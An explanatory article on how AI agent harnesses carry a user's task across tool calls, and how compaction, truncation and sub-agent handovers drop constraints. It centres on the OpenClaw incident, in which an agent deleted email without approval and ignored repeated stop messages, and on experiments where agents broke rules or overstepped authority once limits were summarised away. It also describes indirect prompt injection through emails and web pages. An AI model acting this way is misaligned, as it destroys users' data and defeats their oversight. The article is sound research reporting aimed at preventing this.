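# Why AI agents that lose track of their original task become vulnerable to goal drift and hijacking

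## How an agent carries its task from one tool call to the next

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next action. The tools are programs that do things like fetch web pages, run commands on a computer, and open or delete email. People give agents jobs that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing software or clearing out a mailbox, and over that many steps an agent can stray from what its user asked for. Researchers call this *goal drift*, and it can happen without an attacker. In *hijacking*, an attacker gets the agent to pursue the attacker's goal in place of the user's, or alongside it.

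Goal drift and hijacking both have to do with how an agent keeps track of its task. A person clearing a mailbox still remembers the job an hour later, but a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. If the agent is still working on the right task at step fifty, that is because the text it received at that step stated the task or contained enough traces to infer it.

That text comes from the *harness*, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and manages its history.

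### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does at each step. The harness first builds a prompt that contains the user's request and much else. Software converts the prompt into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and the model generates a response. The response is either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

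In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before adding this request to the prompt, the harness inserts the definitions of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to, and a description of the computer it is running on. The model first issues a command to print the README. The second prompt consists of the entire first prompt, followed by the model's reasoning, the command, and the text of the file.

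Engineers deliberately leave the first prompt unchanged between the two calls, because the provider can reuse the computation from an earlier call as long as the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. This technique, called prompt caching, makes long tasks cheaper, but it does not give the model a memory, so the old text still has to be in the prompt. When a setting such as the agent's permissions changes in the middle of a task, Codex adds a new message at the end and leaves the original in place. The user's request also stays near the beginning, while newer text accumulates after it.

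Other providers work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide for the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. But Anthropic is testing a feature that keeps the conversation on its own servers, so that later requests need to include only the new messages. OpenAI has a similar option, which Codex does not use. These features change where the history is stored between calls, but the model still works from whatever text it receives.

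### The context as a formula

The *context window* is the text a model can read at one step, and it has a fixed maximum length, which has to cover the model's output as well as its input. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSys*, a paper on defending agents against attack, write down the usual way of filling it. In slightly simplified form:

*c*ₖ = *c*ₖ₋₁ ⊕ (*a*ₖ, *y*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the context after step *k*, *a*ₖ is the action the model chose at that step, *y*ₖ is the result the tool returned, and ⊕ means "add to the end". (The full version also adds the model's reasoning.) The starting context *c*₀ holds the system message, the tool descriptions and the user's request, *q*. The model chooses *a*ₖ based on *c*ₖ₋₁.

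The request *q* enters the context once, at the start, and the rule never adds it again. It affects the agent's next action only through the context. If the harness removes *q* at step 200, the agent can follow the request from then on only as far as the remaining text reflects it, for example in the model's earlier remarks about what it was doing. The rule also carries every tool result forward in the same way as the request, including results that turned out to be useless or that somebody has tampered with.

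Some harnesses rebuild the context for each call instead of only appending to it. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, keeps a complete log of each session and constructs a fresh context from it for every call. *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* (Lin, 2025) explains that the framework drops events the model doesn't need, labels the rest and writes them into the prompt. The context is then a function of the log, *c*ₖ = *f*(logₖ), and plain appending is the simplest choice of *f*. Depending on the rules written into *f*, the log can contain the user's full request while the context at step *k* omits it.

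### An assistant reviews an inbox

In a simple example modelled on a real case, a user asks an email assistant to suggest which messages in an inbox to delete, but not to act until told to. The second part of the request is a *side constraint*, a standing instruction on how a task may be done. The *task context* consists of the request, its limits, any approvals the user has given and the state of the work. The assistant has one tool for reading an email and another for deleting one. The delete tool has no lock that enforces the constraint, which exists only as a few words in the context.

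OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes a similar case. A user asks the assistant to clean up newsletters and old promotional mail but sets no such limit. The *Model Spec* recommends that the assistant offer to show a list before unsubscribing from anything, and to archive messages instead of deleting them. The user in the inbox example has explicitly asked for that kind of caution, so the assistant doesn't have to guess.

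The round figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements. The starting context is 3,000 tokens long, with 40 for the request and 2,960 for the system message and tool descriptions. Each email adds 600 tokens, 50 for the call that opens it and 550 for the message itself.

| Emails read | Length of context (tokens) | The user's request, as a share | Email text, as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
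| 1 | 3,600 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 0.44% | 61% |
| 300 | 183,000 | 0.02% | 90% |

After the first email, the request is already a small part of the text, though most of the rest is the system message and tool descriptions, which the product's builder wrote. By the tenth email, messages from other people make up more than half of the text. After three hundred, the request is unchanged, but it accounts for only about one token in every 4,600, and 180,000 tokens of calls and emails separate it from the place where the model writes its next action.

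A model will not necessarily neglect a request that makes up only a small share of its context. Models can often find one relevant sentence in a long text, as people do when reading a contract. Experiments are needed to determine how much the surrounding text weakens an instruction.

### Which text is supposed to count

Every message in the context has a *role*, a label that records what kind of source it came from. Developers train their models to give some roles more authority than others, regardless of how long the messages are. The table shows the main roles in the scheme OpenAI describes, applied to the inbox.

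| Role | Source | Intended authority | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The provider of the model, or the builder of the application | Above the user | General instructions for the email assistant |
| User | The person making the request | Below system | "Suggest deletions, but don't act until told" |
| Assistant | The model | None | Calls to open emails, the list of suggestions so far |
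| Tool | A program the agent has called | None by default | The text of the emails |

OpenAI reserves the system role for its own messages and gives application builders a separate "developer" role, which ranks between system and user. Above all of these is a set of fixed rules that no message can override. Anthropic calls the builder the "operator", and the operator normally writes the system message. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, operators and users. Tool results don't come from principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. In the constitution's example, a user shares an email that contains instructions. Claude should take into account that the email contains them, and decide what to do based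 on what its principals want.

Roles also explain how the user in the inbox example can lift the constraint. Under OpenAI's rules, a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level when the two conflict. If the user sees the list and replies with an approval, that reply is a user message, so it replaces "don't act until told" for the emails it covers, and the assistant may delete them. An email in the inbox that appears to grant the same approval arrives as a tool message, so it cannot override the user's instruction, however official it looks. The application assigns the role, so nothing the sender writes in the email can turn it into a user message.

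The line is less clear than the table suggests, because users can delegate authority to a tool result, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to build a feature generally expects it to follow the project's own instruction files, which the agent sees only as tool output. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in October 2025 that models may in some cases treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. (The notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to the order of authority.) So a model has to judge which instructions in tool outputs the user would want it to follow, rather than disregard them all.

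All of this is intended behaviour, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the specification. Because of how models recognise roles, they sometimes treat a tool result as though the user had written it.

### Two things that can happen to the inbox

Attackers exploit that weakness through *indirect prompt injection*, in which a third party places instructions in content that an agent will read through a tool. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent, because the user unknowingly triggers the attack by asking for the web page, file or inbox that contains the instructions. Wen and colleagues say an injection occurs when a contaminated tool result makes the agent's sequence of actions or observations differ from what it would have been with clean data. Taken literally, any contaminated result meets this definition, because it is itself a changed observation.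 A more informative test is whether the agent's actions change.

In the inbox example, anyone who knows the user's address can attempt this by sending an email. If the assistant opens the message at step 5 and ignores it, the context formula means the text is still there at step 6 and at step 300, and the model processes it again before every action. Wen and colleagues call this persistence, and point out that a longer task gives the attacker more chances. The user's request persists under the same rule, so appending alone does not make either side's words last longer than the other's.

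The other event can happen without anyone acting maliciously. At 600 tokens an email, a context window of 200,000 tokens fills after about 328 emails, and a window of a million after about 1,660. Long before that, each call costs more and, as Lin notes, stale tool output can distract a model from its immediate instruction. Harnesses therefore use *compaction*, which replaces older parts of an agent's history with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons for this: it keeps a long task within the window, and it keeps the active context small, because response quality falls as a conversation grows.

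Bolin reports that users of an early version of Codex had to start compaction by hand, and the harness then used a model-written summary as the input for later turns. Codex now compacts automatically once the token count passes a limit, and OpenAI's servers return output that includes an encrypted item standing in for the earlier conversation. OpenAI's developer guide, *Compaction*, describes this item as opaque and not meant for humans to interpret, so a user could not read it to check whether the compacted version kept an instruction such as "don't act until told".

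The assistant in the example might reach compaction at the three-hundredth email. The harness would then have to shorten 183,000 tokens, nearly all of them emails and the calls that fetched them. The constraint would be in the user's oldest message.

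## The different ways an agent can lose its task

If the summary written at the three-hundredth email leaves out "don't act until told", the assistant can no longer follow that instruction. But agents also stop following instructions that are still in their context. These failures need different fixes, so this section separates four kinds of loss.

*Removal* means that the instruction is no longer in the context. The harness may have cut off the oldest messages (truncation) or replaced them with a summary that omits the instruction. *Dilution* means that the instruction is still there, word for word, but the surrounding text weakens its influence on the model. In an *incomplete handover*, an agent passes work to a sub-agent but tells it only part of the task. *Loss of provenance* means that the context still contains the words but no longer shows who wrote them.

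| Kind of loss | In the inbox example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The summary lists the emails reviewed but not the instruction to wait | Look for the instruction in the context |
| Dilution | The instruction is 180,000 tokens back, and the assistant deletes anyway | Put the same instruction in a short context and see whether the model obeys it |
| Incomplete handover | The assistant tells a sub-agent to clear out the promotions folder | Compare the sub-agent's starting context with the user's request |
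| Loss of provenance | A demand in an email turns up in the summary as a next step | Trace each item back to the message it came from |

Removal and dilution look the same to the user, because the emails are gone either way. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), a study of what compaction does to an agent's rules, distinguished them by experiment. An agent worked first from a long, uncompressed history that contained a rule, then from a summary without the rule, and then from the same summary with the rule put back. It broke the rule only when the rule was missing, so the length of the history did not cause the violations.

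An agent can also fail without losing its task. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, sorts failures by what is wrong with the text in the context window. One of his categories is "context poisoning", in which an error gets into the context and the model can't get past it. In his example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing one of the original *Pokémon* games, in which a thirsty guard wants lemonade. The model spent many hours looking for tea, which is what the guard wants in a 2004 remake. None of the four kinds of loss covers this failure, because the model still had its goal but was wrong about how to reach it.

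### Goals, constraints, approvals and reasons

The goal is usually the part of the task an agent is least likely to lose, because most of what the agent writes refers to it, and a summary meant to keep the work going has to mention it. If the goal does disappear, the user will probably notice, since the agent stops or starts doing something else.

A side constraint is easier to lose. Chen's example is an office assistant with a standing rule against emailing anyone outside the company. The summary records the state of the work but omits the rule, which is old and unrelated to the current step. The assistant keeps working as competently as before, so the user has no warning until it emails an outsider.

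An agent can lose the record of an approval or the limits attached to it. If it loses the record but keeps the constraint, it asks again, which takes a minute of the user's time. It's worse if the agent keeps the approval but loses its limits. For example, a user might agree to the deletion of some newsletters, but the summary might include only "user approved deletions".

An agent can also lose the reasons behind its plan. Suppose the assistant left an airline's message off its clean-up list because the user hasn't taken the flight yet. If the assistant keeps the list but loses the reason, it may add the message when the user later asks for a more thorough clean-up.

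The instructions that harnesses give the summarising model cover these parts unevenly. Anthropic's default prompt for compaction on its servers, as documented in May 2026, calls for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and doesn't mention constraints or approvals. Anthropic's *Context editing* includes a longer default prompt for compaction that runs in the developer's own software. That prompt covers any constraints the user specified, the rationale for decisions and any promises made to the user, but not approvals. A model may include a constraint without being instructed to.

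### What the frameworks keep

Many developers build their harnesses from a framework, a library of ready-made parts. Some frameworks don't shorten the conversation history until the developer tells them to. LangChain shows developers how to add a summarising step in its framework, LangGraph. Microsoft's Agent Framework also leaves the developer to choose a method.

Once switched on, most of these methods protect the system message and the latest messages. LangChain's *Short Term Memory API Reference*, which covers the LangMem library, and Microsoft's *Compaction*, the guide for Agent Framework, both describe this pattern. Microsoft's *autogen_core.model_context* lists several methods for AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, and LangChain's *SummarizationMiddleware* describes a newer component for LangChain agents. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, is unusual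 in protecting the original request by design.

| Framework and method | What stays word for word | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| LangMem, summarisation | System message, and messages beyond a token limit | A summary replaces it |
| LangChain, summarisation middleware | Latest 20 messages | A summary replaces it |
| AutoGen, buffered | Latest *n* messages | Dropped |
| AutoGen, head and tail | First *n* and latest *m* messages | Dropped |
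| Agent Framework, truncation | System messages and at least the latest 32 groups of messages | Dropped, oldest first, until the history is short enough |
| Agent Framework, summarisation | System messages and at least the latest 4 groups | A summary replaces it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, trimming | Latest *N* turns | Dropped |
| Google ADK, compaction | Recent events | A summary replaces it |
| Claude, compaction at a token threshold | System prompt | A summary replaces it |
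| Claude, clearing of tool results | User and assistant messages, tool calls, and the latest 3 tool results | A short placeholder replaces each result |
| Inspect, summarisation | System messages and the original input | A summary replaces it |

(In Agent Framework, a tool call and its result form one group, and the minimums in the table are those of the C# version. LangMem makes an exception for the last message within its limit, which it keeps if it is a user message or a tool call.)

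Protecting the system message from compaction works. Chen found that compaction didn't make agents break a rule more often when it was in the system message, but did when the same rule came from a user message, a memory entry or a tool. But the application's builder writes the system message, and the user, whose task it is, normally can't add anything to it.

An agent with a small buffer can lose the user's request very early. The sample agent in Microsoft's *Model Context* has a buffer of five messages, and it keeps its system message outside the buffer and adds it to every call. If the email assistant used the same design and stored each tool call and each result as a message, the user's request and the first two emails would fill the buffer, and the request would be gone by the time the assistant had read a third.

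Whether an agent loses its task can even depend on the programming language. Microsoft's Agent Framework offers a sliding window, which drops older parts of the conversation. The C# version counts user turns, and a turn includes everything the agent does in response to one user message. If the agent opens three hundred emails after a single request, that is all one turn, and the request stays. The Python version counts groups of messages, and each email the agent opens adds a group. If it were set to keep the latest twenty groups, as in Microsoft's example, it would drop the request once the agent had opened twenty emails.

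This sort of loss can happen in the middle of a single job, not only in long conversations. In LangChain's *How to Manage Long Context with Summarization*, the tool-using agent goes through the summarising step after every tool call, before the model runs again. The harness can therefore replace the user's request with a summary while the agent is still working on it.

Clearing old tool results leaves the user's messages alone, but it can still remove instructions, because agents often read those through tools. If the assistant opened a company policy on deleting email at the start of the job, it loses that policy when old results are cleared, unless the developer has exempted the tool. By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens.

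Some harnesses shorten a request before the model reads it. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's system that turns any user message or tool response over 10,000 tokens into a file and shows the model only the first 1,000 tokens. The agent can open the file to read more, but if it doesn't, it will miss a constraint on the last page of a long brief.

Microsoft (2026) points out that when a provider's service stores the conversation, the developer doesn't have to manage compaction but can't control it either. Agent Framework's own compaction settings have no effect in that case.

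### When the reasoning doesn't come back

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Anthropic's interface returns this reasoning to the developer in *thinking blocks*. The model sees its earlier reasoning at the next step only if the harness sends the blocks back and nothing strips them out. Without them, the assistant can see that it left an email off the list, but it may have to guess why.

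Anthropic offers developers an optional rule that clears old thinking blocks. By default, the rule keeps only the thinking from the most recent assistant turn. A new turn starts when the user sends a message, not when a tool returns a result, so an assistant that reads three hundred emails after one request keeps its reasoning throughout. In the inbox example, if the user replied to approve the list, Anthropic's servers would clear the reasoning behind the list just before the assistant acted on it. Developers can set the rule to keep more thinking, and some Claude models keep all of it by default when the rule is off.

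An agent can also lose its reasoning when a developer rewrites its history. Recent Claude models accept old thinking blocks only if the earlier text hasn't changed. If a developer replaces the start of a conversation with their own summary, the agent therefore loses the thinking in the later turns too, even if the text of those turns stays the same. Anthropic's on-demand compaction can preserve that thinking under certain conditions, but its compaction at a token threshold cannot. Anthropic recommends keeping more thinking blocks where continuity of reasoning matters, but gives no measurement of how much worse an agent does without them.

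### Handing part of the task to a sub-agent

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* follows a sample session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The user asks Claude to have a sub-agent research how the software handles session timeouts, and then to fix the problem. Claude gives the sub-agent a one-line task, to research session timeout handling in the codebase. The sub-agent starts with a fresh context that contains this task, a short system prompt, the project's instruction file and most of the main agent's tools. It doesn't get the user's conversation with Claude or the notes Claude saved from earlier sessions.

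Leaving all that out makes sense because the sub-agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a 420-token answer, which keeps the main agent's context small. In this session the sub-agent needs little else, because it only has to look something up.

An agent can also lose a constraint when it delegates work. Suppose an email assistant told a sub-agent to clear out the promotions folder but didn't pass on the user's instruction to wait. The sub-agent would have a tool for deleting email and no instruction to wait before using it. Anyone who checked the main agent's context afterwards would still find the user's instruction there. Putting constraints in the project's instruction file helps with most sub-agents, but Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan agents skip that file to save space.

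According to Lin, Google's framework by design gives each sub-agent only the minimum context it needs, and the sub-agent has to use tools to fetch anything more. This works well when a sub-agent can tell what it lacks, such as the contents of a file, but one that was never told about a prohibition has no reason to look for it.

Information also gets lost when a sub-agent reports back. The main agent receives only the sub-agent's final text and a few figures on token use and running time. If the sub-agent relied on a misleading file, the main agent gets the conclusion but may never learn where it came from.

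### Which role a summary gets

Summaries cause a similar problem. A summary mixes material from the user, the model and its tools, but the harness has to put it into the conversation under a single role. Frameworks differ on which role to use. LangChain's middleware inserts the summary as a user message, as the source code reproduced by Supermodel Tools shows, while an older LangChain guide to LangGraph used a system message. OpenAI describes a synthetic assistant message for its Agents SDK, and Anthropic's example of compaction in the developer's own software also uses an assistant message.

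System, user and assistant messages carry different authority, so no single role suits the whole summary. If the summary goes in a user message, a sentence from a stranger's email carries the same authority as the user's own words, and in a system message it carries more. An assistant message has no authority, so putting the summary there avoids this problem, but the user's constraint then loses its authority too.

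Careful wording can make up for some of this. In Anthropic's example, the original request to analyse some files and write a report becomes a statement by the assistant that "the user requested" the analysis, so a model can still work out who asked for it. But unlike a role label, a sentence about what the user wants could come from anywhere, including an email.

### Two difficult cases

Suppose the summary of the inbox session includes the user's goal of cleaning the inbox and the assistant's progress (300 emails reviewed, 212 marked for deletion), but omits the instruction to "ask first". This is the removal of a side constraint. It differs from dilution because the model couldn't recover the instruction however closely it read the summary. It isn't goal drift yet, since the assistant might still decide to check before deleting anything.

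A practical test is whether the summary permits anything the user's request ruled out. By that test, a summary with the wording "likes to be consulted" has also lost the constraint, because a preference allows exceptions that the original instruction didn't.

It can help if the user also wrote "ask first" in an instruction file. Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a similar file called AGENTS.md, but restores sections of it after compaction only if someone has turned that option on.

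In the other case, an agent is comparing suppliers for its user, and one supplier's web page includes an instruction for visitors to send in their company's contact list. When the harness compacts the history, the summary includes the user's full request, but it also lists sending the contact list to the supplier under "next steps". None of the user's instructions have been removed, but the summary no longer shows that the request for contacts came from a web page and not the user. This could happen without an attack on the summarising model, because default prompts call for next steps and the page's instruction looks like one. If the summary had recorded where the request came from, the agent could still have considered that when deciding whether to comply.

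Some items from tool results belong on the agent's to-do list, such as a project's own instruction to run the tests before submitting a change. The model needs to know where each item came from to tell that instruction apart from the supplier's demand. This is much harder once both are on the list without their sources.

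## What disappears when an agent's history is summarised

The inbox example is real. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had OpenClaw running on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old email from some of her accounts when she pointed it to another inbox. Her request, reproduced in Willison (2026), was to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email without asking. Yue sent messages from her phone at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop, but it kept going. She had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes.

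Reports differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

Yue blamed compaction. She wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. Outsiders can't check her account because neither she nor OpenClaw's developers published the summary or the session log.

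Her explanation accounts for the difference between the two inboxes, but it leaves some questions unanswered. Yue told another user of X that she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, but hadn't worked out whether she had. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since she sent those after the compaction she describes.

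The agent's earlier job may have mattered too. It had permission to archive email in the other accounts but not in this one. If the summary described both jobs as a single clean-up, it would have extended that permission to the new inbox. Nothing published shows that this happened to Yue, but in a later experiment, a summary did turn a request for suggestions into a deletion job.

### The same request in an experiment

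Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, rebuilt the incident with a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. The agent's delete tool needed no separate approval. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary, using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. A scripted user then sent a short message, such as "Continue.", that didn't authorise deletion.

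The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times, with a different phrase each time, giving 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of them, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30. When the researchers reran the same 100 continuations with the constraint restated in the first message after compaction, it did so in 13.

OpenClaw's summarising prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, but only 25 of the 100 sessions started from a summary that kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). These percentages are rough, because sessions that share a summary aren't independent and the 25 sessions came from only five summaries.

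The 13 sessions in the restated condition are harder to explain. The constraint was in the user's newest message, much closer to the agent's next action than it had been in the original history. If the missing constraint had been the only problem, restating it should have brought deletions back to zero.

In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary dropped the constraint and also redefined the task as deleting promotional and spam email, when the user had only asked for suggestions. If a user then repeats "don't act until I tell you to", the agent still has a deletion job waiting for approval, and it could easily mistake "keep going" for that approval. In one of the 13 failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails.

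The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because Wang and colleagues didn't test a summary that restored the original goal as well as the constraint. Some of the 13 failures may have happened because the model occasionally ignores a constraint that is in its context. Still, the model followed the constraint in every session while it had the user's original request. Someone in Yue's position would do well to repeat the whole request after compaction, not only the prohibition.

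### How often a constraint survives

The inbox experiment covers one instruction and one model. For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, such as waiting for approval before sending a message or giving measurements in metric units. They added each one to the first user message in 150 long histories, divided equally among ordinary chats, work by tool-using agents and long research sessions. Most of the histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether a reader could still recover the constraint from the remaining text. A human annotator labelled 50 of the results without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with all of them.

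On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but that figure combines very different methods. Two of them don't write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes tokens that a small model rates as unnecessary, and both lost almost every constraint. The published rates average about 6% across these two methods and the four summarisers built on downloadable models, and about 50% for GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model that the researchers tested on fewer but longer histories.

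Even GPT-5.4-mini was erratic, keeping 98% of the constraints in the research sessions but under 7% in the chats when it used OpenClaw's prompt. The chats were an unusually hard test because the researchers made each one by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date by the last.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test, using 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, along with the coding sessions in which agents worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Most methods did better here than with the inserted constraints, partly because agents sometimes restated a constraint while working, so it appeared again later in the history.

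In the tool-using histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens but fell considerably as the history grew. The summaries hardly got longer. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote 533 tokens on average for a 10,000-token history and 631 for one ten times as long, so a constraint in the longer history had far more material competing with it for space.

Constraints were also more likely to survive the later they appeared. With the same model and prompt, 36% survived from the first user message, 57% from the middle of the history and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the summarising instruction, which comes at the end, close to the latest messages. When they halved the length of the history, retention from the first message rose to 59%, but retention from the last message barely changed, which fits their explanation. Users usually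 state their constraints at the start, along with the request, where the constraints are most likely to be lost.

Emphatic wording helped constraints survive summarisation, but most were still lost. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-using histories with Anthropic's default prompt, labelling a constraint as important raised retention from 9% to 22%. Adding that it applied for the rest of the session raised this to 24%. The highest retention for any wording was 38%, with OpenClaw's prompt. Repeating a constraint also helped, but most of the benefit came from the first ten repetitions. Wang and colleagues therefore propose storing constraints separately from the summary.

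To test how the loss affected behaviour, researchers gave gpt-oss-120b new requests that tested six of the constraints and let it respond freely or call tools. After compaction, it complied 32% of the time, barely more than the 28% it scored without ever being given the constraint. It complied 73% of the time with the full history and 99.7% of the time when the constraint was restated after the summary.

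That last figure is much better than the result of restating the constraint in the inbox experiment. In this test the agent was responding to a new request, so the summary's description of the old task didn't matter. This supports the idea that a redefined task caused some of the 13 failures. However, the agent here also had only one response in which to go wrong, while the inbox sessions went on for many steps.

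### What agents do once a rule is missing

Each session in Chen's *Governance Decay* begins with a rule, continues with ordinary work, and ends with a request that the agent can only carry out by breaking the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software counts violations by checking the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the count doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

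The main study has 1,323 episodes, 27 for each combination of seven models and seven conditions. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent did what the rule forbids, for the three conditions that matter most here.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
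| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

No model broke a rule it could still read in the full history. After the history was summarised, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. Those two took the prohibited action more often than when they had no rule at all. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look routine while leaving out the rule against it. For DeepSeek, the difference between 37% with no rule and 59% after summarisation amounts to six episodes, so it could be chance.

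Chen's test with GLM-5.1 is still the clearest evidence that dropping a rule from a summary causes an agent to break it. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the rule was removed from the summary and 0% of the time when it was put back. The full history was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result can't show that a rule would hold up in a context of 100,000 tokens.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with five models in simulated workplace tasks. In one task, the agent sorts a mailbox but may not delete messages. Agents never exceeded their authority when compaction kept the limits on it, but did so 87% of the time when compaction left those limits out. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 87% measures how often agents overstep once the limits are gone, not how often summarisers drop them.

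Ying and colleagues also varied whether the agent had a forbidden action available. Unsurprisingly, agents that had lost their limits committed no violations when no such action was available.

Chen's main runs agree with these results. Agents never broke the rule when a judge model found it in the compacted text, and broke it 38% of the time when it didn't. This evidence is weaker because judging whether a rule has survived is less reliable than checking a tool call. When Chen had three judge models assess the same 81 summaries, pairs of judges agreed on 62% to 83% of them, and one judge marked the rule as missing in every summary. The difference in violation rates remained when the judges' majority vote decided whether the rule was present.

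### The summariser matters more than the agent

In most harnesses, the same model does the work and writes the summaries. Chen separated the two jobs by having each of three models continue from summaries written by each of the three. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a violation, with 15 sessions per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
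|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked very safe in the main study because its own summaries kept the rule. When it worked from another model's summary, it broke the rule in more than half of the sessions. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser, not the agent. The table mostly supports this, although the agent also makes some difference. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time and Claude 33%. A team that changes the model writing its summaries should therefore test again for lost constraints, even if the agent stays the same.

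The effect also depends heavily on the kind of rule. Five of Chen's nine tasks use an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in languages other than English. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four use safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, and violations of those rose by only 6 points. Developers train models to refuse requests that break safety norms, so an agent is likely to refuse even if the summary omits the rule. Sending an email in French isn't generally harmful, so the rule is the agent's only reason not to do it. Yue's instruction was similar, because deleting old newsletters is normal for an email assistant and the only reason not to was that she had asked it to wait.

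This also means that a developer can get a false sense of security by testing an agent only on obviously dangerous requests.

Compaction put rules outside the protected system message at risk wherever they came from. In Chen's test with three models and the five organisational rules, it raised violations by 50 points when the user had stated the rule, 45 when the rule came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result. These differences are small for a test of this size.

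Whether a rule survives summarisation depends largely on how short the summary has to be. Chen deliberately set a tight word limit so that the rule had to compete with other content for space. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Few developers would choose a 15-word summary, so the results at looser limits are a better guide to ordinary use. But a long job can be summarised several times, and in another of Chen's tests the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

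Chen also ran the test with components from existing frameworks, 20 times for each combination of component and model. DeepSeek broke the rule in 65% of runs using LangGraph with a summarising step and 95% using LangMem's summariser. GLM broke it in 70% of runs with LangMem, even though GLM's summaries had kept the rule in the main study. AutoGen's buffer, which keeps only the latest messages, dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 runs.

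The rate for the OpenAI Agents SDK was 35%, but Chen supplied the summary in that case, so the figure isn't a measurement of OpenAI's own compaction. Nor do the other figures amount to a ranking of frameworks. Developers can change the settings, and 20 runs with one or two models can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the particular task. What they do show is that the loss isn't peculiar to Chen's own test harness. (Chen also found that an attacker can make it more likely by planting text in a tool result.)

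### Why task scores don't reveal the loss

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction makes agents do worse on long tasks. Their agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, and worked for hours on three benchmarks, which involved reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small language models. The researchers varied how much text could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 compactions per run.

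Frequent compaction hardly changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It clearly lowered only those of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, and mainly on the research papers, where its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

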